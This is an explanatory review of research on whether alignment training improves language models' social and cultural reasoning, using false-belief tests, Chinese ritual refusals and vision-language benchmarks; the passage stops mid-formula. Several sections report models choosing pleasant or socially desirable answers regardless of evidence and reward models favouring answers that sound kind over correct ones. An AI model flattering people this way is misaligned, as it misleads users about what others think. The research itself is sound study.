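# Does alignment training improve social reasoning in language models, or only its surface?

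## How models are aligned and how their social reasoning is tested

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training is everything that follows, and most of it trains the model to follow instructions, give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. A model that has been through post-training is called an aligned model, whatever methods were used. Aligned models usually do better than base models on questions about what people feel and intend, but researchers disagree about why. Post-training may improve a model's reasoning about other people, or it may only make the model better at recognizing feelings that someone has stated or shown and at producing answers that sound considerate. The difference matters most when the people in question follow customs that the model does not treat as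 the default.

### A guest refuses twice

A host offers a guest more dumplings, and the guest smiles and declines. The host offers again, and the guest declines again. Does the guest want more?

If the words and the smile are taken at face value, the guest is full, feels content and would like the host to stop asking. At many tables that is correct. But CARLA's *Chinese Refusals*, a guide from a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a convention under which a guest should normally refuse several times before accepting. It distinguishes these near-obligatory "ritual" refusals from "substantive" ones, where the guest means no. Someone who applies this convention infers that the guest may well want dumplings, wishes to show concern for the host's trouble, and expects a third offer. If the host now clears the table, the guest should be satisfied according to the surface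 reading, but may go home hungry according to the cultural one.

In China, a guest's "no" to more food does not always mean "yes", because some guests are full. But a refusal tells the host less where courtesy demands it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all guests want more food. Where people speak plainly, perhaps 5% of those who want more refuse twice, compared with 90% of those who do not. The chance that a guest who has refused twice wants more is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. Where courtesy demands refusal, the two rates might be 90% and 100%, and the chance becomes 0.90 / 1.90, or about 47%, which is barely different from the 50% the host started with.

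So the host needs other evidence of whether a refusal is genuine. *Yes or no* (2020), a study of 264 role-played conversations in Mandarin, reports that genuine refusals often came late, in softened form, with a specific outside reason, while courtesy refusals were often immediate, brief and vague. These cues do not apply reliably in other languages. In Persian, the known marks of an insincere refusal may fail to separate ritual refusals from real ones, according to *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian* (Babai Shishavan, 2016). General politeness is not enough either, since *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often gave polite answers that broke Persian custom.

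The host needs cultural mental-state modelling, which is the ability to infer what a person believes, feels or intends from the conventions that apply to that person rather than from a default set. The inference has to be about the individual, because a guest who grew up in Toronto with Chinese parents may follow either convention, or switch between them depending on who is cooking.

### The training stages

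In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next across a very large collection of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it continues documents rather than answering questions in the ordinary sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes a sample from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

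Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model so that each good answer becomes more probable after its prompt. They do this by minimising the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, where π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y given prompt x. Lambert describes this stage as mostly teaching format, which forms the base for following instructions.

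Preference optimisation then uses comparisons in place of model answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to one prompt and a rater picks the better. A separate reward model learns to predict such picks, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. This is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that, given a standard model of how raters choose, developers can skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

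L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the answer the rater rejected. As before, π is the model in training. π₀ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT, so each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1, used here as the implied probability that the rater would prefer y⁺. The constant β sets how much a given shift counts, so with a smaller β the model has to move further from the reference copy to reduce the loss by the same amount.

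In this example, the prompt is the host's problem and there are two answers of a few sentences each. The preferred answer, y⁺, advises the host to clear the plate, and the rejected answer, y⁻, advises a third offer. The reference copy assigns them log-probabilities of −42 and −40, so it favours the rejected answer. At the start of training π equals π₀, so both log-ratios in the loss are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −40 and −45, the preferred answer gains 2 and the rejected one loses 5, a difference of 7. With β = 0.1, the default in the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loss falls to −log σ(0.7) = 0.403. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.50 to 0.33, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

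Nothing in this formula refers to the guest. The loss falls whenever the answer that the rater liked becomes relatively more probable. A model can lower it by making better inferences about guests or by adopting a blanket rule that a second "no" is final. If all the raters come from places where a second "no" is final, the blanket rule is enough. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim as selection. They write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people share, without asserting it half the time. On that description, preference training selects among abilities that the base model already has. Whether it ever adds to them is an open question.

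Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or avoid content judged harmful. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a harmless system politely refuses dangerous requests and avoids offence and discrimination, but that views of what is harmful differ between people and cultures. Safety tuning needs no separate algorithm, since developers can add refusals to the SFT examples or mark the cautious answer as preferred in a DPO pair. It could affect social reasoning because guessing what a stranger believes from where they come from can look like stereotyping to a rater.

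Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and is rewarded for correct answers rather than for answers human raters prefer. Few questions about other minds can be checked this way, so any benefit for social reasoning mostly has to carry over from training on other kinds of problems.

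The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several models through post-training, lists SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for the open model OLMo 2 7B. For Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, and a further alignment stage comes last. The stages also contribute unequally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took on topics such as immigration. SFT set most of these stances. Preference optimisation on standard data changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same stances. Stances on immigration differ greatly from inferences about guests, but the result suggests that an aligned model's behaviour shouldn't automatically be attributed to RLHF or DPO.

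### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The best-known test uses a story in which a character misses a change. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts the version that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried on children in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The children had to point to where Maxi would look. To choose the blue cupboard on purpose, a child has to separate what Maxi believes from what is true. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to it, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

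Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote twelve new stories on this plan for language models. In one of them Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. In the false-belief version, Sean goes to the kitchen for food, and Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief version she moves it while he watches, and he goes to the kitchen afterwards. Either way Sean comes back and wants to go on reading. The last sentence breaks off before the place, and it has two forms, which makes four versions in all:

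| | "Sean thinks the book is in the …" | "Sean goes to get the book from the …" |
|---|---|---|
| Sean was away (false belief) | box | box |
| Sean watched (true belief) | basket | basket |

The researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "box" and "basket" as the next word. This method suits base models because it only requires them to continue a text. Each story mentions both places equally often, and the researchers vary which place comes first and which comes last, so that a model cannot score well by always choosing the place mentioned last. That gives 16 versions of each story and 192 items in total. People who passed the attention checks got about 83% of the items right.

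The true-belief versions are essential because a model that always named the original hiding place would get every false-belief item right without tracking anyone's belief. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) therefore counts a false-belief item as passed only if the model also passes the true-belief version. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do the same, with good reason, because switching between "thinks" and "goes to get" changed which belief condition their 17 open-weight models got wrong.

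The test has limits even when researchers run it well. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that it covers beliefs but not emotions or intentions, and that a person can fail it for unrelated reasons, such as poor attention. It also requires no cultural knowledge, since Sean's belief follows from what he saw and a reader in Tehran or Toronto will work it out the same way. The guest's wish about the dumplings, however, depends on a convention that nobody in the scene mentions, so a perfect score on all 192 items would tell us very little about whether a model could infer that wish.

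Researchers also disagree about what passing a theory-of-mind test would mean. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that some credit a model with theory of mind when its answers match people's, while others require it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation. A lookup table could meet the first standard. Much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from this difference in standards.

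### Three meanings of "implicit"

Critics of alignment training often say that it helps with explicit social questions but not implicit ones. Researchers use "implicit" to mean at least three different things.

Trott and Kouwenhoven each vary the wording of the final sentence while keeping the story before it the same. "Sean thinks the book is in the …" names a mental state, while "Sean goes to get the book from the …" does not.

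Elsewhere the word describes the scene. A picture of a weeping child shows the child's sadness openly, but when a hungry guest smiles and declines dumplings, an observer can only infer the hunger from the situation and the custom. The wording can be explicit when the scene is not, and the reverse. The "thinks" ending is explicit in its wording, yet nothing in the story states what Sean believes. Conversely, a story can describe Sean as furious with Anna, while the question is about what he will do next and contains no mental word.

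The remaining sense, applied inference, means using a conclusion about someone's mind or background to predict, judge or respond, without being told to draw it. A model may say that the guest might be refusing out of courtesy, and explain the custom, when asked outright, but the same model may have the host clear the table when asked to plan the rest of the dinner. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then leading models from OpenAI and Google, could track beliefs in social scenarios but struggled to choose suitable actions based on them.

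The "goes to get" ending complicates this slightly, because completing it means predicting an act, which requires a small step from belief to behaviour. That step is very easy here because the story names two places and one of them clearly must fill the blank, whereas a host planning a dinner has no such hint.

Evidence about one of these abilities is not evidence about the others. A model may cope with a change of verb but miss a wish that nobody displays, or identify the wish but never use it. In the strict sense, an implicit item is a question that one can answer only by working out a mental state that is neither named in the wording nor shown in the scene. Many items labeled implicit in published tests don't meet this definition.

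### Comparing a model with its own parent

Suppose an aligned model scores 90% on a test of social reasoning and a base model from another developer scores 60%. The gap could come from alignment, but it could equally come from differences in the models' size, architecture or pretraining text. A high score for an aligned model alone is even less informative, since its base model might have scored just as well. Only a comparison between an aligned model and the base model it was built from holds these factors fixed, so any difference in scores must come from post-training or from how the researchers ran the test.

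Identifying the base model that a fine-tuned model was trained from takes some care. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares a base, an SFT and an aligned version in each of seven model lines. For InternLM2 7B, the developers had released two candidates for the base. One had received additional pretraining, and the documentation showed that the SFT model was trained from the other. Using the wrong one would have mixed the effects of the extra pretraining into the estimated effect of fine-tuning.

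Researchers often can't test the base model behind an aligned one, because leading developers seldom release their untuned models. Even some open-weight models lack a released base version, as *Olmo 3* (2025) notes of Qwen 3 32B. Nearly all the usable evidence therefore comes from small and mid-sized open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, and it may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are especially useful because their developers release training data and checkpoints from every stage. *Represented but misread* uses Olmo 3 7B, which has three lines of models trained from one base: one tuned for explicit reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. Because the three lines share a base model, differences between them cannot come from pretraining.

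Comparing even a properly matched pair of models can be misleading, because the two models react differently to the same prompt. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested models on what one character thinks another believes, using questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 9% and the instruction-tuned version 94%. But base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach the top score when the prompt laid out the steps, so much of the gain may reflect how the model handles a question without such guidance rather than a new ability. Comparing word probabilities, as Trott and Kouwenhoven do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

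A matched comparison also measures the cumulative effect of every stage after pretraining, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues stress about their own figures. Their "instruct" models include some that had only SFT and others that had both SFT and DPO. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers need checkpoints from before and after it, or two models trained with and without it.

The main question has four possible answers. The first is that alignment improves only the surface, so aligned models read stated or visible feelings well but are no better than they were before alignment at modelling what people from different cultures believe, want and expect. The second is that alignment brings out real inference, because a model rewarded for cooperative replies has to work out what the speaker means. Kouwenhoven and colleagues test this idea, which they call cooperative pressure. The third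 is that safety tuning leaves the inference unchanged but alters what models say. The fourth is that present tests cannot settle the question. Hu and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that very different computations can produce the same answers.

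## The view that alignment improves only surface social inference

One recent statement of the surface view comes from Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, who conclude that architecture and alignment have improved "surface-level reasoning", while a genuine, culturally informed theory of mind remains an open challenge. Their evidence is a set of questions about pictures. The view also has an argument about training behind it, which would deserve attention even if nobody had run a test:

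1. Raters prefer answers that sound perceptive and kind.
2. A model can write such answers without working out what anybody believes.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, so it need not strengthen the tracking of beliefs.
4. Scores should therefore rise on questions about stated or visible feelings and lag on questions about unstated beliefs.

### What a rater can see

The claim about raters is the easiest to support. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, most of which favoured the models or found them level with physicians. In one, clinicians rated answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum without knowing who had written them. They gave a high empathy score to 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6%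 of evaluations. These clinicians were not training a model, and the accuracy or length of the answers may also have influenced them. Still, a reader can tell at once whether a reply is warm, but would have to ask the patient to check whether it is right about what the patient fears.

In RLHF, a reward model then learns to imitate the raters, and more can be lost at that step. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what such models base their choices on. Each prompt concerns one of ten cultures and comes with four answers, only one of which fits that culture. The best model, Qwen3-235B, chose the fitting answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But most of the models relied more on surface features, such as linguistic patterns or an explicit cultural label, than on cultural content. Such a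 model might prefer advice that opens with "in Chinese culture" to advice that simply tells the host to offer the dumplings again.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. Each pair offers a kind reading of someone's behaviour and a less kind one, and the kind reading is correct in 85 pairs. If the raters always recognise the correct reading, a model that always picks the kind one wins 85 comparisons, and a model that works out what the person thinks wins all 100. Now suppose the raters recognise the correct reading in only 5 of the 15 pairs where the less kind reading is correct, and choose the kind reading in the other 10. The always-kind model then wins 95 comparisons and the accurate model wins 90, so the reward would discourage a model from inferring what people think.

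The argument does not establish that training takes this shortcut. How far the reward misleads depends on how much the judge can detect, which varies between judges. Zhang and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion parameters with 17 different reward models, and the reward models that scored higher on their test produced models that did better on other cultural benchmarks. *CRISP* (2026) describes a reward model built for scenarios that leave the cultural norm implicit. A base model may also have learned to infer beliefs from its pretraining text, and training on a reward that does not measure this ability does not necessarily erase it. Only tests can settle whether implicit inference lags.

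### A benchmark made of pictures

High scores on explicit emotion questions are common. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six aligned models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. Testing the claim that models lag in implicit inference requires harder questions, preferably about more than one culture. Al Nazi and colleagues built CulturalToM-VQA to provide them.

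They selected 394 images of social scenes. Of these, 221 came from FindingEmo, a set of emotional scenes gathered from the web, and 173 came from CulturalVQA and CVQA, two collections that native speakers and cultural experts helped make. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, described each scene, listed its emotional, mental and cultural cues, and wrote questions with four options. After review by two annotators with a background in cultural studies, who had spent 40 hours preparing, 5,095 questions remained. Each belongs to one of six task types and one of four difficulty levels, which range from perceiving a basic mental state to reasoning about beliefs about other beliefs.

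| Task | What the model has to work out | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state attribution | an emotion, desire or state of knowledge, from visible behaviour | 1–2 |
| False belief | what someone wrongly takes to be true | 2–4 |
| Perspective coordination | what different people can see or know | 2–4 |
| Non-literal communication | the meaning behind irony, hints or indirect requests | 3–4 |
| Social norm violations | whether someone has broken a norm, given their intentions | 3–4 |
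| Multi-agent reasoning | the mental states of several interacting people at once | 4 |

The researchers tested ten open vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input. The models came out between May 2023 and August 2025, and most have 6 to 9 billion parameters. The best, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answered 93.9% of the questions correctly. On a balanced sample of 481 questions, the majority vote of three people was right 98.3% of the time. False belief was the hardest task, with accuracies from 19% to 83% depending on the model. The recent models scored 97% to 100% at difficulty level 1, but at level 4 even the top performers scored 56% to 87%.

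The lowest of these scores are weak evidence about social reasoning. Llama 3.2 11B Vision scored 15.8% overall when the prompt asked for only a letter, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to produce a usable letter. It scored 64.3% when it first listed the objects and relations in the scene. The 83% score is the one that matters, because that model could plainly do the test and still fell well short of people.

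These results fit the surface view only loosely. As the view predicts, performance is near the ceiling on visible feelings and lower on mistaken beliefs. But Al Nazi and colleagues also count non-literal communication among the more tractable tasks, even though a hint or an ironic remark conveys an intention that nobody has stated. Their false-belief questions are also less implicit than the label suggests. A still picture cannot show someone missing a change, so the text of the question supplies the limit on what the person knows, and the model has to set aside what the picture shows. This may be difficult partly because the model has to combine a picture with a text that contradicts it.

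The paper is also inconsistent about multi-agent reasoning. Its conclusion lists "multi-agent perspective coordination" as a weakness, but its results list multi-agent reasoning among the tractable tasks. Perhaps the conclusion refers to perspective coordination, a separate task in the table. All the multi-agent questions are at level 4, where scores fell most. If models did well on them, other questions at that level must have lowered the average, most likely those about false beliefs and broken norms. The drop at level 4 is therefore weak evidence that models cannot track several agents' mental states at once.

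### High scores without the picture

Al Nazi and colleagues then removed the pictures and asked three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models the same questions. These are the percentages correct:

| Source of the images | Model | Without picture | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 94.6 | 95.7 |
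| CVQA | Qwen-VL-Chat | 39.1 | 61.7 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| FindingEmo | Qwen-VL-Chat | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.5 | 92.9 |

Without the image, the oldest model loses about 20 points, while Qwen2-VL loses only 0.1 points on the CulturalVQA images. This result weakens the surface view as well as its rivals. On the surface view, aligned models read visible feelings well, but a model that scores 93.5% without seeing any faces has not shown that it reads them. Before testing the models, the researchers asked two raters whether each of 533 sampled questions needed its image. The raters agreed with each other 76.7% of the time, the lowest agreement on any of the five qualities they judged. The researchers took this as confirmation that the questions test visual reasoning, but the scores in the table suggest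 that they do not.

Al Nazi and colleagues' explanation is a positivity heuristic, meaning that the model chooses the most harmonious or socially desirable answer regardless of the evidence. They argue that RLHF for helpfulness and safety instils this habit, which leads a model to guess the pleasant option when it should say that it cannot tell. Their appendix gives two examples. One asks what feeling a group of children most likely shares, with the options disappointment, nervousness, confusion and "happiness together". The other asks whether a boy sitting in a basin feels worried, comfortable and at ease, bored, or upset that somebody is watching. Without the picture, all three Qwen models answered that the children were happy and the boy was comfortable, while people said that they could not answer.

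Both examples fit the heuristic, but they do not explain the scores in the table. The 2023 model chose the pleasant option both times, as later models did, yet it scored only 40% without pictures. The examples also do not distinguish a learned habit of kindness from ordinary guessing. Children photographed in a group usually are enjoying themselves, so a person forced to guess would choose the same answer.

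Al Nazi and colleagues do not report how often the correct answer is also the most pleasant one. A model that always chose the most pleasant option would score 93.5% only if that option were correct in about 93.5% of the questions, including those about broken norms and mistaken beliefs. That may be the case, and it would fit the lower scores on norm violations, where the correct answer should more often be unpleasant. They acknowledge other possible clues in the wording, and they did not filter the wrong options adversarially, that is, by discarding questions that a model could answer from the text alone. GPT-4.1 wrote both the right and the wrong options, so the right ones may differ in style. At the higher levels, the question also describes some of the situation, which might legitimately be enough to answer it.

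The answer key makes the heuristic even harder to detect, because a kind guess and a correct inference usually lead to the same answer. The annotators removed content that perpetuated stereotypes or showed people in an undignified light, which was reasonable for the sake of the people in the photographs. Al Nazi and colleagues say that these removals tilted the correct answers towards harmonious, competent or neutral states. It is unclear how much the annotators removed. The paper reports 7,092 generated questions, which implies a loss of 28%. But one question for each permitted combination of task and level would come to 13 per image, or only 5,122 in total, which would imply a much smaller loss.

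### Generations are not training stages

All ten models in the study were already instruction-tuned, so Al Nazi and colleagues could compare newer models with older ones but not models before and after alignment.

The developers' reports cast doubt on the RLHF explanation for the Qwen models. *Qwen-VL* (2023) describes two stages of pretraining followed by instruction fine-tuning. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the same three stages and mentions no preference training. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) is the first to describe DPO, which follows SFT. So the score without pictures rose from about 40% to 93.5% between two models whose reports describe no preference stage. When DPO was added, the score rose by 1.1 points on the CulturalVQA images, fell by 0.2 on CVQA and did not change on FindingEmo.

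This does not rule out an effect of preference training. A report may omit a training stage, and fine-tuning on answers written by an aligned model could pass on that model's habits. But Wang and colleagues also used a newer language model and pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images, and a stronger language model would be better at spotting the right option from its wording. The study shows that recent small vision-language models answer most of these questions from the text alone and do worst on false beliefs, although it is a conjecture that alignment caused either result.

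### Kinder readings in other tests

A preference for pleasant readings should cause the most errors where the pleasant reading is wrong. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of actors portraying set emotions, so each clip had a known answer. The body clips showed the actors from the neck down, and the voice clips used meaningless sentences. Google's Gemini Pro 2, an experimental model from early 2025, recognised 85% of positive gestures and 59% of negative ones. People scored 76% and 77% in the earlier studies that validated the clips. Gemini Flash 2 had a similar gap, at 80% and 51%, and both models also did better on positive voices than on negative ones.

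Piterman and colleagues call this a positivity bias, but the errors they recorded suggest trouble telling negative emotions apart rather than a tendency to see positive ones. The models tended to mistake sad gestures for disgusted ones and frightened gestures for ashamed ones, and two of the three tended to mistake angry gestures for disgusted ones. The sample of clips was also small, with 14 positive and 20 negative gestures that each model judged 20 times. Piterman and colleagues consider RLHF the most probable cause, partly because the newer models showed the larger gap. They say that comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions would isolate its contribution, but they had no base models to test.

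The clearest evidence that models interpret behavior more kindly than people do comes from ratings of motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the colleague to the hospital, the regulator or a newspaper. Models and people mostly agreed that reporting showed better character than silence, but their ratings of his motives differed. On a six-point scale, the models rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, on average, and his wish to harm or humiliate 1.07 points lower. People rated him 0.66 points more hostile when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and about equally helpful, while every model rated him more helpful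 when he reported it.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar profile in four much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This is one of the few results in the debate that covers leading models from late 2026. Nobody can say whether the models or people are right about a fictional physician, so the gap shows that their judgments differ, not that the models are wrong. The models also didn't judge everyone favorably. When the physician kept quiet, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rated his sense of duty and his concern for others lower than people did.

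With Gemma, Wu and Shi could also compare the model's ratings of motives with its internal representations of them. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activity, and trained them on short stories that state why someone acted. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on one scale, where 0 is the level of stories that state an opposite motive and 1 is the level of stories that state the motive outright. When the physician reported the fraud internally, concern for others scored 0.05 on the probe and 0.79 in the model's rating, while duty scored 0.69 on the probe and 1.18 in the rating. The two scores for the wish to harm were close, at 0.10 and −0.02. The model's ratings thus attributed more virtue to the physician than the probe detected, as we would expect if the surface view were right. There did not seem to be a hidden suspicion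 of malice, though, because the probe found hardly any.

Further results from the same study count against the idea that Gemma uses a heuristic that ignores evidence. Wu and Shi had Gemma explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. At most 1% of its completions mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added one sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less. Gemma interpreted the employee's motives charitably by default but changed its interpretation when the story included evidence of a grudge. This sensitivity to evidence helps when a story mentions the relevant fact, such as a guest's hunger, but not much when the only clue is a custom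 that the story leaves out.

Other studies find similar tilts in different settings. *PACIFIC* (2026) asked a model to infer users' personality traits from their stated preferences. The model identified every "high" trait correctly but only 0% to 40% of the "low" ones, such as a preference for routine over new experiences. Its overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 85.7% when it judged from abstract answer choices instead, which suggests that its errors were not simply due to a lack of knowledge about personality. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems retold emotional content to one another in long chains. On a seven-point scale from negative to positive, disgust drifted from 1.01 to 4.09, slightly above neutral, while joy and hope fell by less than 0.25 from the top of the scale. If retelling merely blurred emotions, joy should have drifted towards the middle as well. *PACIFIC* attributes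 its result to RLHF, but neither study separates the effects of alignment from those of pretraining.

The nearest thing to direct evidence about the reward comes from image generation. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI art, found that reward models gave negative emotions lower scores even when the prompt asked for them. DanceFlux, a generator with strong aesthetic tuning, drew happy faces on request but failed on most negative ones, while an unaligned generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, followed the negative prompts much better. The tuned generator thus had trouble with the same kind of emotions that the reward models scored low. However, drawing a sad face is a different task from recognising one, and the two generators are not a matched pair.

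### What the few matched comparisons add

Studies often compare matched base and aligned models on false-belief stories, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues do, but rarely on how kindly the models interpret motives. Wu and Shi attempted the second kind of comparison with the base version of Gemma 4 12B, but its ratings were too compressed to be useful. Its ratings of stories with opposite motives differed by only about half a point, compared with about 2.5 points for the aligned model. The probe found no more malice in the base model than in the aligned one. This does not support the idea that alignment had suppressed a darker reading, but the evidence is thin because only two of the base model's layers passed the checks for malice.

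*Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using clinical vignettes that convey emotions without emotion words. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the two versions differed by less than 0.01 on each of two sets of texts. The base model already encoded feelings that the vignettes never name. This counts against the view that alignment teaches models to read feelings, even superficially, and fits the view that preference training selects among abilities the model already has.

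Alignment can still change how a model uses what it encodes. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) shifted the internal states of OLMo 2 32B in a positive or negative direction and tested whether the model's choices followed, using checkpoints from four stages of training. The positive–negative direction was nearly the same at every checkpoint, but the model's choices began to follow it only at preference optimisation. The experiment cannot confirm the positivity heuristic because it tested the model's own induced states, not its reading of other people. It does make the proposed mechanism more plausible, because preference training linked the model's choices to a distinction between good and bad that the model already encoded.

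The same design could test the heuristic itself if pleasantness no longer gave away the correct answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) shows one way to do this for personality questionnaires, which is to make models choose between statements that are about equally desirable. Across nine instruction-tuned models, this greatly reduced the tendency to give flattering answers, while the models could still largely reproduce the personalities they had been told to adopt. If CulturalToM-VQA used similarly matched options, such as whether the boy in the basin is content or proud, a model without the picture would have to guess.

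## The view that alignment brings out real inference about speakers

The rival view starts from the same raters as the surface view but expects them to reward replies that address what the speaker wants. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, give the example of a user who asks, "Have you seen my phone?" A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned replied that it had seen the phone. "It's in your bag" would have been a better reply, because someone who asks this wants to find the phone. If raters consistently prefer replies like the second, preference training should make a model better at working out what people want from what they say.

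A rater can judge whether an answer addresses what the user wanted to know more easily than whether it is right about a patient's fears or a guest's hunger, because the rater only has to imagine asking the question. Training should therefore improve a model's reading of the user more than its reading of people the user describes. A model might become very good at inferring what a host wants to know but remain poor at predicting what the guest would like to eat.

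### Cooperation as a training signal

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on people assuming that others are cooperating. Listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say enough but not too much. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. In an example from Ruis's study, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." Taken literally, this does not answer her question. Esther assumes that the reply is relevant, sees that it would be if work kept him away, and concludes that he means no. Linguists call a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

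Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, connected this account with training. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they argued that children are constantly rewarded for cooperating in conversation and excluded if they do not. They wrote that instruction tuning rewards similar behaviour in a model, which may improve its ability to coordinate with another person's perspective. Kouwenhoven and colleagues later called this idea cooperative pressure.

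The hypothesis was meant to explain a gap between base and instruction-tuned models. Van Duijn and colleagues gave three tests to four base models, seven instruction-tuned models and 73 children aged seven to ten. In one story from the Strange Stories test, a girl hopes for a rabbit at Christmas, unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The child or model has to say whether this is true and why she says it. On average across the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while several of the larger tuned models reached or passed it.

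This comparison could not isolate the effect of training. The best tuned models, such as GPT-4, came from different families than most of the base models and were probably larger. OpenAI had not published exactly how it produced its tuned GPT-3 models, so Falcon 7B is the only clear pair of base and tuned models, and the tuned Falcon failed every question about what one character thinks another believes. The prompts also differed, since tuned models answered questions much as the children did, whereas base models completed sentences and were given the correct answer before explaining it. Prompt format can greatly affect scores. The tuned GPT-3 scored much lower than in earlier work, and the researchers thought this was probably because they had asked it open questions instead of giving it text to complete.

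They also suspected that the base models had relevant knowledge that the test format did not bring out. Citing evidence that models acquire most of their capacities in pretraining, they suggested that instruction tuning teaches models to apply what they know appropriately. On this hypothesis, alignment brings out an ability that models may already have. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested it on false-belief stories and called the answer nuanced.

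There is also a mathematical version. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of coordination between models that each have partial information, summarises work by Nguyen (2024) in which a speaker chooses words by combining two components:

S(u | z, c) ∝ S₀(u | z, c) × L(z | u, c)

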